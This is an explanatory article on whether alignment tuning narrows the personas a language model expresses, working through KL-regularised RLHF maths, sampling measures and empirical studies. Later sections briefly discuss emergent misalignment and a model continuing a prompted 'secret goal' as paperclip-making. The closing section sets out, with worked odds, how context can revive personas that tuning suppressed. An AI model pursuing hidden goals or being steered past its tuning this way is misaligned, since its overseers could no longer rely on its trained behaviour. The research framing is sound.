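# Whether alignment tuning collapses the range of personas a language model can express

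## Base models, alignment tuning and three meanings of collapse

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two steps. They first train a base model, which learns only to continue text of the kind found in books, websites, code and conversations. They then apply alignment tuning, also called post-training, which is all the later training that makes the model a helpful and safe assistant. A base model can continue a sermon, a ransom note or a forum argument in a fitting voice, while a tuned model answers nearly everything in one voice. A tuned model's answers to the same question also resemble each other more than a base model's do.

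Researchers disagree about what has happened to the other personas. Alignment tuning may have destroyed them, or it may only have made them rare unless a user asks for them, and some of the narrowing may have happened before tuning. People use "collapse" for all three, but evidence for one need not be evidence for another.

### Prediction, sampling and temperature

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities: P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and so on to the end. Training adjusts the network to make the training texts as probable as possible (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). To generate text, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities,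 appends it and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce many different answers, and a single answer is weak evidence about the distribution it was drawn from.

The usual way to adjust the variety of a model's output is to change the temperature, t. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) describes this as raising each token's probability to the power 1/t, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution towards uniform, and as t falls to 0, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 100%. If four tokens have probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, a temperature of 2 changes them to roughly 77%, 8%, 8% and 8%.

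Raising the temperature makes nonsense more likely along with good alternatives. In an experiment from *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), a temperature of about 1.9 raised the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of an Olmo model's continuations to that of its training data. But the distributions still differed. More of the continuations fell outside the region that real ones occupy, and a separate language model assigned them lower probability.

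### Why prediction teaches a model many personas

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write stiffly at work and loosely to friends but still have one persona, because the way they respond to each situation stays the same. For a model, a persona is a set of traits, values and style that its text expresses consistently enough to predict further text.

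Prediction is also why models learn personas. If a document opens with three paragraphs of a furious restaurant review, a model that has picked up the writer's temper and taste for sarcasm will predict the fourth paragraph better than one that has picked up only grammar. Training rewards that small gain repeatedly, on documents by an enormous number of people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the same point in *The Persona Selection Model* with two other examples. A network needs some model of Barack Obama to continue his speeches well, and it has to simulate the participants in a forum thread and their goals to continue the thread well.

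One can picture the result as a weighted mixture:

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(persona | prompt) × P(text | persona, prompt)

The sum runs over all the personas the model can simulate, and the prompt shifts their weights. This is an idealisation, since no network stores a numbered list of characters, but it explains how developers could, early on, get a rudimentary assistant from a base model without changing its parameters. Marks and colleagues describe a prompt that places fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The base model continues in the same manner and so responds as an assistant.

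### What alignment tuning adds

Lambert compares a base and a tuned model on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. The tuned Tülu 3 405B names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The persona that a tuned model shows by default, as in the Tülu reply, is called the Assistant.

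Alignment tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. This uses the same objective as pretraining, but on much narrower data, and the model learns the format of question and reply.

In preference tuning, people or other models compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Both methods use judgments of whole answers and make some answers less likely, whereas SFT only provides examples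 to imitate.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces preference judgments with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Lambert notes that a run can repeat the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, and that many developers of reasoning models have removed the drift penalty. A plain right-or-wrong reward gives no extra credit for finding a second, different correct answer.

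Most companies publish only the final model, which makes it hard to tell what each training stage did. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the checkpoints and data for a family of models, so outsiders can measure variety after every stage. One branch goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, and another applies RLVR directly to the base model.

Olmo 3's developers deliberately mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of its pretraining, so even the base model has had some exposure to assistant-style text. Some developers in 2026 also no longer use the plain three-stage sequence. They tune a set of specialist models (more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Lambert) and then train one final model on guidance from all of them. Findings from the three-stage sequence may not carry over to models trained this way.

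### Default spread, prompted range and support

A claim that alignment tuning causes collapse can be about default spread, prompted range or support. Default spread is how varied a model's behaviour is when nobody requests a persona. Prompted range is how much its behaviour differs when users request different personas. Support is everything to which the model gives more than zero probability.

Suppose a model has four personas (a kindly assistant, a sarcastic teenager, a trial lawyer and a ship's cook), and each appears 25% of the time when the prompt doesn't request one. The entropy of this distribution is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each persona's share. The effective number of personas, exp(H), is the number of equally common personas that would give the same entropy, which here is exactly 4. If tuning raises the assistant's share to 97% and leaves the others at 1% each, H falls to about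 0.168 and the effective number to about 1.18.

Taking the exponential of the entropy makes ratios meaningful, because doubling the number of equally likely words doubles the effective number but not the raw entropy. *Divergent discourse between protests and counter-protests* (2016), a study of the language around two rival hashtags, uses the same conversion for this reason. By this measure, the model has lost about 70% of its default spread.

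All four personas are still in the support, though, and each may still appear on request, depending on how rare it has become and how much weight the request carries. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability in-context steerability and describes it in Bayesian terms. The model starts with a prior over possible sources of the text and should update it on the contents of the prompt. In the table below, a user asks for the lawyer, and the weight of the request is the factor by which it multiplies the odds on the lawyer. The weights are invented for illustration.

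| Model | Lawyer's default share | Effective number | Weight of the request | Lawyer's share on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 25% | 4 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| Tuned, responsive | 1% | 1.18 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Tuned, unresponsive | 1% | 1.18 | 10 | 9% |
| Tuned, other personas buried | 1 in a million | 1.00 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The responsive and unresponsive models behave identically until someone asks for a particular persona. A study that samples only default answers, however many, therefore cannot distinguish them or show that the prompted range has shrunk.

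There is evidence that real tuning can weaken steerability. Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three model families on tasks such as predicting one person's opinions from a few examples. The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. One possible explanation they suggest is that tuning creates priors too strong for the examples to override, as happens to the lawyer in the last row. They also divide default variety into coverage, which is how many of the valid answers a model produces, and distributional alignment, which is whether it produces them in the right proportions, such as those of a population's opinions.

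Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the function which turns a network's scores into probabilities gives every token a positive value. Tuning therefore almost never removes anything from the support, if support literally means every output with nonzero probability. Whether a behaviour ever shows up matters more in practice, so Wu and colleagues count what appears at least once in n samples. A behaviour with probability s per sample does so with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. A persona with a probability of 1% has about a 15% chance of appearing in 16 samples and a 95% chance in 300. A persona with a probability of one in a million almost certainly won't appear in either.

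Their tests concern correct solutions to problems, but they show how much a model's default behaviour can differ from what it can produce over many attempts. On a leg-counting puzzle, a model trained with RLVR succeeded on 28% of questions in one attempt, compared with 4% for the model it started from. With 1,024 attempts per question, the starting model reached 40% and the trained one 30%.

Sampling settings can also shrink the support itself. Many setups sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability. If a single token determined which persona spoke, this rule would keep all four personas in the base model but only the assistant in the tuned one.

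### Variety of words, ideas and speakers

In the worked example, we assumed that someone could identify the persona behind each answer. Real studies mostly measure lexical, semantic or logical diversity instead, which is easier. Lexical measures count distinct words and phrases. Semantic measures represent each answer's meaning as a vector and compute the distances between the vectors. Logical measures use a classifier to predict whether one answer entails or contradicts another.

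The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), is a semantic version of the effective number that needs no categories. To compute it, one builds a table of similarities between all pairs of answers, rescales it, and takes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and equals the number of answers if they have nothing in common. Many measures in the survey *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) also amount to an effective number of distinct items.

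These measures can move in opposite directions on the same text. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt from the Olmo 3 models. On story-writing prompts, the fully tuned reasoning model scored 0.80 for lexical variety, against 0.23 for the base model, but its semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and its Vendi Score from 6.9 to about 2.6. The tuned model's stories used more varied wording for more similar content, so measuring vocabulary alone would suggest that tuning made the model more diverse. The logical measure stayed at 1.12, where anything above 1 means that the answers contradict each other more than they agree.

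These scores also don't identify the speaker. A judge, a pirate and a nurse who all explain that the Earth orbits the Sun express nearly the same meaning, so a semantic measure may rate them as near-duplicates. Sixteen unrelated stories told by the same narrator will score as diverse. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures detect that a distribution has narrowed but cannot show which perspectives have gone.

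Measuring persona variety directly is possible but awkward. *Improving Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models with Possibility Exploration Fine-Tuning* (2024) has models generate descriptions of people, then computes the entropy of each attribute, such as gender, separately. This comes closer to measuring persona variety, but it can miss how attributes combine. If half the sample is old women and half is young men, gender and age both look balanced, though only two kinds of person appear. Describing varied people is also a different skill from speaking as them.

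Researchers hold three main views of what tuning does to personas. One is that tuning collapses the distribution because its objectives concentrate probability on a few kinds of output. Marks and colleagues instead propose, in their persona selection model, that tuning selects and refines one default persona while the others remain available. A third view is that much of the narrowing is already present in the base model. All three views leave open whether the Assistant has traits that stay recognisable across conversations, or only states that each conversation samples afresh.

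## The view that tuning collapses the distribution

Tuning favours some outputs over others, and on this view that is enough to explain why tuned models sound alike. Researchers call the result "mode collapse", a term from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model that often produced only the same few outputs. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build tuning data, links mode collapse to a loss of creativity and of variety in meaning.

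The mathematical argument for this view is strong, but the measurements are more mixed. The model that popularized the term also turned out not to have had the training that people blamed for the collapse.

### The 2022 dispute

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus, a pseudonymous researcher working at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with its instruction-following model text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model replied almost identically every time that there was no one answer to the question, often giving its next token a probability above 99%. The base model's replies varied widely. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

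Raising the temperature didn't reverse the effect, as it should have if tuning simply worked like a lower temperature. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the replies kept to the same template but soon became incoherent. janus also edited replies partway through and let the model continue. It usually continued in a way that fit the edit, then returned to nearly the same closing sentence. janus called these recurring endings attractors and found none in the base model, even at low temperatures.

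The most extreme attractor in the post comes from an anecdote by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Researchers there had accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it continued ended up at a wedding party. In at least one case, the model inserted a section break, dropped the original story and began a new one about a wedding.

Some prompts did not produce the collapse. When janus presented the random-number task as a session in a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution than davinci did. The tuned model could evidently still produce the missing numbers in the right context.

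The post's original title named RLHF as the cause. In November 2022 janus added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. It later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, a form of SFT.

In March 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. It found no preference for 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the tuned ones. The reply also revisited a story that janus had found suspiciously repetitive, in which the narrator keeps walking out. With the untuned davinci, the narrator left in six of ten completions, although these were sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model repetitive.

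That reply also has problems. Commenters pointed out that davinci was not the base of either tuned model, and the author added the correct one, code-davinci-002. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 then showed that RLHF had lowered the entropy of that model's answers and worsened its calibration, which is how well its probabilities match how often it is right. One commenter also objected that the entropy of single tokens could entirely miss sameness between stories, because stories that always end in a wedding may still be quite unpredictable from one token to the next.

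The exchange showed that a model can collapse without RLHF and that one RLHF model did not collapse on the best-known test. The theory is a better guide to what RLHF does in general, which the exchange could not show.

### What a reward does to a distribution

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) starts with reinforcement learning in its simplest form. Let π(x) be the probability that the model produces text x, and r(x) the reward for that text. Training maximises the expected reward, Σ π(x) r(x). Moving probability from any text to a higher-scoring one increases this sum, so at the optimum the model produces only the text with the highest reward, or several texts if they tie.

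A better reward model would not prevent the collapse. Korbak and colleagues point out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the model explored every possible text, the optimal model would still assign all its probability to the best one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to the objective, and treats the usual penalty for drifting from the original model as a way to offset it that developers have to tune carefully.

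That penalty is normally based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model π₀:

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) [ln π(x) − ln π₀(x)]

The divergence is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Training now maximises the expected reward minus β × D(π‖π₀), where the coefficient β sets the price of drifting. The optimum is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rearrange the formula to get r(x) = β [ln π\*(x) − ln π₀(x) + ln Z], and put this into the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves β ln Z − β D(π‖π\*). Training cannot change the first term, and the second is at its best when π equals π\*.

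Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the base model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. Tuning therefore reweights outputs the base model could already produce.

Suppose a base model answers a certain prompt as persona A 60% of the time and as persona B 40% of the time. If both receive the same reward, exp(r/β) is the same for both and the split stays at 60:40. If raters slightly prefer A and its reward is 0.1 higher, then with β at 0.02, the odds of A increase by a factor of exp(0.1/0.02) = exp(5), or about 148. The odds rise from 1.5:1 to about 223:1, and B's share falls to about 0.45%. The effective number of personas drops from 1.96 to 1.03.

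| β | Factor by which the odds on A grow | B's share after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 20% |
| 0.04 | 12 | 5.2% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 0.45% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ | about 1 in 4 × 10⁴³ |

The penalty does little to protect minority personas because it stays small even when one disappears. If the model never expressed B, the divergence would rise only to ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. With a β of 0.02, the penalty would be about 0.01, which is less than the 0.04 gain in expected reward.

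The result depends on the ratio of the reward gap to β, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is also known. *MaD-RL* (2026), which trains models to match a chosen distribution of outputs, uses a coefficient of 0.04 in one experiment. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β during training. Its developers chose a target for the divergence, and a controller raised β whenever the model drifted too far. *SD-MAR* (2026), a recipe for training models to reason about several images at once, drops the penalty, as many recipes for reasoning models do. It does so to encourage exploration, and limits the size of each update instead. Those limits slow the model's drift, but they don't tie it to its starting point as the penalty does.

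The example treats a persona as one output with one reward, but a real persona can produce many texts. Its weight after tuning is its old weight times the average of exp(r/β) over those texts. When β is small, the few highest-scoring texts dominate that average, so a persona that is usually mediocre but occasionally scores very high can gain more weight than one that is reliably good. Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain how reward grows with divergence during training.

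B's share never reaches zero, however. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives every output some probability if the base model does, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. But the proof guarantees only that each output's probability stays above zero, which is also true in the last row, where nobody would ever see B.

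The effect on prompted range depends on β. A request that multiplies the odds on B by 1,000 would raise its probability from 0.45% to about 82%, but would make no practical difference at a β of 0.001. However, the formula applies to each prompt separately. If a user asks for B and raters prefer answers that comply, B earns the higher reward on that prompt and tuning makes it more likely. The theory therefore predicts that default spread shrinks wherever raters have a favourite, but that prompted range shrinks only if raters mark B down even when a user has asked for it, or if what the model learns on ordinary prompts carries over to such requests.

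### Why common settings specify a narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that better optimisation would not cure collapse. Under common settings the optimum π\* is itself concentrated, so even an algorithm that works perfectly will produce a narrow model.

Their argument uses the ratio between any two outputs at the optimum, in which Z cancels:

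π\*(A)/π\*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β)

When the rewards differ, a weak penalty turns a small gap between them into an enormous ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001, the value in the last row of the table, as an example of a low coefficient. *kl collapse*, a personal write-up of their paper, calls that value typical for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for reasoning models.

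When the rewards are equal, as they are for all correct answers in RLVR, the exponential term is 1 and the ratio is the same as in the base model. If the base model reaches the right answer by a standard method 99 times for every time it uses an unusual one, the optimum keeps the ratio at 99 to 1, whatever the value of β.

Calling the equal-reward case collapse can fairly be disputed, because a 60-to-40 split remains 60 to 40, and if the 99-to-1 split is too narrow, the base model was already too narrow. The equal-reward result does show that this kind of training doesn't tend to correct an imbalance. The objective creates a concentration that wasn't already there only when the reward gap is large compared with β.

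GX-Chen and colleagues propose correcting the target by raising the reward of good outputs that the base model rarely produces. In the example with equal rewards, adding 0.02 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.008, to persona B's reward would give an even split. In their tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, this kind of adjustment increased diversity without lowering quality. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence did not preserve variety by itself, though many researchers expect it to.

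### Raters who prefer the familiar

The theory needs reward gaps, and it isn't obvious where these would come from when answers are correct and their styles are equally good. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed a source they call typicality bias, in the paper that introduced Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method meant to recover lost variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they found that annotators tend to favour responses to which a base model already assigns high probability, even among responses matched for correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the resulting collapse to the data and not purely to the algorithm. Collecting more comparisons from the same kind of rater would not remove the bias.

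Suppose typicality bias adds a familiarity bonus of α × ln π₀(x) to the reward, on top of real quality. By the formula for the optimum, the probabilities of texts of equal quality are then proportional to π₀(x) raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, and a text that was 1,000 times as likely as another becomes a million times as likely, while the 60-to-40 split moves only to about 69 to 31. Typicality bias therefore mainly harms things that were already rare, such as an unusual voice or an odd opening line.

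Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so one token at a time, while here the power applies to whole texts. Raising the temperature therefore can't simply undo the effect. This may be part of why turning up the temperature on a tuned model tends to produce nonsense before variety, though janus's test of that used a model without RLHF.

Typicality bias can also explain the narrowness of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI fine-tuned on samples that people had rated highly. If raters prefer familiar answers, the highly rated samples will be more alike than the full set, and a model that imitates them faithfully will be narrower too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that SFT has no built-in bias towards collapse. Some models start out more diverse than the target data and others less, and fine-tuning can move both kinds closer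 to it. Whether SFT narrows a model depends largely on which examples the developers kept.

### How much narrower tuned models are

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of next tokens a model chooses between. They calculated this number, which they call the branching factor, by dividing the entropy of the model's whole output by the number of tokens and taking the exponential of the result.

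The researchers drew 50 outputs per prompt from base and tuned Llama models, on tasks that ranged from exam questions to news, stories and continuations of random strings. Tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the output. Because these reductions compound, halving the branching factor over 20 tokens cuts the effective number of texts by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Tuning also had a larger effect than model size, model generation or prompt complexity.

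Length is a possible confound, because the branching factor tends to fall as a text goes on, even in base models and even when the prompt is a random string. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model's own text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again. Longer answers could therefore look more concentrated for reasons unrelated to tuning. But length can't explain the gap between base and tuned models at the first few tokens, where both have written the same amount.

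The branching factor gives little information about who is speaking. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses between two tokens at each of two steps, and another that chooses between four at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2, but if the first token determined the persona, the second model would have twice as many personas as the first.

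Yang and colleagues also doubt that tuning destroys the alternatives. In one experiment, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of the text, and the much smaller tuned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a word wherever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these insertions came early, and they were enough to lower the base model's branching factor. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that tuning steers a model toward stylistic openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations that the base model could already produce. This is consistent with the formula for the optimally tuned model, which only reweights the base model's existing outputs.

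Comparing complete answers is a more direct test. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, each answer 200 questions ten times. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Liu clustered answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The base model's ten answers formed 9.26 clusters on average, and the tuned model's formed 3.58. All ten tuned answers fell into one cluster for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

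The size of this gap depends heavily on the set-up. The main comparison stopped each answer after 40 tokens. When Liu raised the limit to 200 on a subset of 50 questions, the tuned model's average rose from 3.02 clusters to 8.30. Part of that increase occurs because longer texts overlap less in their character pairs, but the main comparison's figure still describes short answers. Other models also narrowed far less. The fully tuned Tülu 3 averaged 9.31 clusters and its Llama base 9.46, a difference that was not statistically significant.

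Grouping answers by meaning showed more collapse than grouping them by characters. All ten answers fell into one cluster for 79% of the 790 questions, compared with 40% under the character-based measure. For example, the ten answers to "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?" were worded differently, but all said the seeds pass through harmlessly. The meaning-based measure is shaky, though. When Liu tried two models for representing meaning on 50 questions, both found widespread collapse, but their cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated. Liu considers this result an independent replication, but it could equally mean that at least one of the models is a poor guide to which questions have collapsed.

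*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) comes closest to studying personas. Mohammadi had the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B each invent 100 customers, one at a time, and write each customer's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The two versions differed starkly, but the models are small and several generations old, so the numbers are of historical interest.

| Attribute | Base model | Chat model |
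|---|---|---|
| Myers–Briggs personality types | All 16 | 6 |
| Nationalities | Wide range | American, Chinese and a few Mexican |
| Ages | Under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35 |
| Gender | About 80% male | Almost all female |
| Sentiment of reviews, from −1 to +1 | −0.75 to +0.97 | Nearly all close to +1 |

Many of the chat model's customers were called Emily or Samantha. Mohammadi also found attractors like those that janus had described, this time in a model that had been through RLHF. The chat model described the computer scientist Grace Hopper in four distinct ways, and when Mohammadi changed "She was" to "She was not" partway through a description, the model returned to one of them. The chat model had also undergone SFT, so the comparison doesn't show that RLHF alone was responsible. Only the reviews required the models to speak as the customers as well as describe them.

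### Incoherent text as variety

All of these comparisons use the base model as the standard, and base models produce a lot of poor text. A contradiction, a change of subject or a false answer raises a variety score just as a new idea does. Some of the measured loss of variety may therefore be an improvement.

Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that this is a real problem. They tested models on science and mathematics exam questions, first with cautious sampling (a temperature of 0.6, restricted to the most likely tokens that make up 90% of the probability) and then at a temperature of 1 with no restriction. The base model Llama-3-70B fell from 78% correct to 63.5%, while its tuned version fell from 78.5% to 75.9%. Much of what the base model added under freer sampling was wrong. For their main measurements, Yang and colleagues kept the 90% restriction, partly to keep the base models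 coherent, but this removes only some of the bad output.

Liu inspected the base model's answers and judged them factually meaningful and not random text. This is only partly reassuring on TruthfulQA, because a coherent answer may repeat the misconception that the question was designed to elicit. To distinguish a loss of errors from a loss of variety, researchers need to check the quality of every answer as well as count the different ones.

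The base model in Mohammadi's study generated coffee machine reviewers under the age of ten, who are unlikely buyers and should not count in its favor. But even without the children, its customers range up to nearly 70, while the chat model's stop at 35. Greater coherence also doesn't explain why the chat model produced almost no men and hardly anyone who disliked the machine.

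## The view that tuning selects a default persona and keeps the others

If tuning mainly changes which persona is the default, a model's personas should become much less varied when the prompt doesn't specify one, but the range it can produce on request should shrink much less. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues implies roughly this pattern. For example, a chat model may repeatedly invent women in their thirties when no persona is specified, yet still write a convincing retired man when asked.

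*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) also starts from the expectation that a tuned model can still express other personas. It aims to make a chosen persona hard to elicit even on request, which would be largely pointless if ordinary tuning already did that.

### From simulated authors to the Assistant

A language model can write a coherent page even though the millions of people who wrote its training corpus often contradict each other. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains how, using a toy encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believe one set of statements (A), a third believe another (B), and a third believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten statements by a single author, and trained a small network to predict them without any information about who wrote each one.

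The network then produced articles, of which 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author and 36% only the third kind. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The articles contradicted one another on the disputed statements, so the network as a whole had no consistent position on them. Andreas concludes that the network is not an agent but can act like one of its authors given the right internal state.

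Andreas also describes an earlier experiment with real text, in which a network learned to predict 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing any star ratings. One of its neurons predicted whether a film review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron's value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Real models infer the author of a text less cleanly than the toy model did. In one of Andreas's samples, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese until their mother died, but also that she always used to make it for them.

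*Simulators*, a post by janus, gave the idea its best-known name. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the post appeared in September 2022, just before ChatGPT. Janus argued that GPT is a simulator and that the characters and processes in its text are simulacra. This distinguished GPT from the three kinds of AI that safety writers had spent years comparing: agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. A simulator can produce an agent without being one, just as the laws of physics govern both a mouse and a rock without having the mouse's goals.

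*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot's character as a distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation so far, which each new line narrows. The paper illustrates this with a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. When the guesser gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which shows that it hadn't settled on one at the start. The paper adds that a chatbot with a hidden monologue could write the object down there. Today's reasoning models can do this.

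They were describing the base model, though. They mention that RLHF can make a model less creative, but they do not discuss what tuning does to the distribution of characters.

### What the persona selection model adds

Marks and colleagues claim no originality for the general idea. Their contribution is to extend it through tuning. Pretraining, they propose, gives the model a distribution over personas, which includes competing hypotheses about the Assistant in a dialogue: it might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then counts as evidence. If developers train the model to give reply y to prompt x, every hypothesis h changes in weight according to how well it predicted that reply:

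P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h)

Suppose the base model gives equal weight to a patient Assistant and a curt one, and the patient one is four times as likely to write each training reply. After three replies, the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of the patient Assistant, and the curt one has about 1.5% of the weight. The tuned model still has a distribution over both, and the text of a later conversation conditions it further.

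Training on an example also shifts every trait that tends to go with the behaviour it shows. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then claimed that the United States has 38 states. A speaker who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues give a similar explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general. Training on plain statements can have a similar effect to training on examples. A model trained on many paraphrases of the claim that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German answered in German when told it was Pangolin.

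Marks and colleagues explicitly deny that the Assistant is a single, coherent persona across contexts. Two conversations can condition the distribution over personas differently and so bring out different Assistants. Sometimes no Assistant appears, for example when a model has to repeat one word many times, which may lead it to produce text that resembles its pretraining data.

"Selection" can also mislead because no speaker in the pretraining data was the Assistant. Minder and colleagues describe the Assistant as assembled from fragments of many speakers' personas, and worry that it may therefore value things its developers never intended. Some of its abilities are also new. For example, no persona in the pretraining data knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so on this account tuning teaches the model that the Assistant knows it.

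Much of the behavioural evidence in the post concerns where the Assistant came from. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model continued by giving that goal as making paperclips. This goal is common in stories about AI takeover and is unlikely to have come from Anthropic's training. These examples are decent evidence that the Assistant draws on characters the model learned before tuning, but they don't measure how well those characters survive tuning.

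*R²A* (2026), a method for training models to use personas, splits a model's behaviour into persona selection, which determines the persona that applies in a given context, and persona realisation, which turns that persona into actions. A tuned model could select a ship's cook every time a user asks for one and still play him badly. Reweighting hypotheses about which persona applies explains selection, but leaves open whether tuning damages realisation.

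### How a rare persona can return

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked out what it takes to bring back a behaviour that tuning has made rare. They treat the model as a mixture of just two components: P₁, which shows the behaviour and has weight α before any prompt, and P₂, which does not. Once the context contains some text s, the odds on P₁ become

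α/(1 − α) × P₁(s)/P₂(s)

so every sentence that P₁ predicts better than P₂ raises them. Wolf and colleagues prove that if α is above zero and the components are different enough, some prompt will bring the model's average behaviour as close as one likes to that of P₁. Tuning that reduces a behaviour without removing it leaves it recoverable.

Suppose an assistant is tactful by default but gives a blunt persona a weight of 1%, so the odds of the blunt persona are 1 to 99. Five blunt sentences then appear in the conversation, each three times as likely to come from the blunt persona as from the tactful one. Together they multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which makes them 243 to 99 in favor of the blunt persona.

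| Blunt sentences in the context | Blunt persona's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 8 | 98.5% |

A rarer persona takes only slightly longer to return, because the number of sentences needed grows with the logarithm of its rarity. A persona that starts at one in a million passes 50% at the thirteenth sentence. Under the weakest penalty, the KL-regularised optimum left persona B a share of one in 4 × 10⁴³, and even then 92 sentences would be enough.

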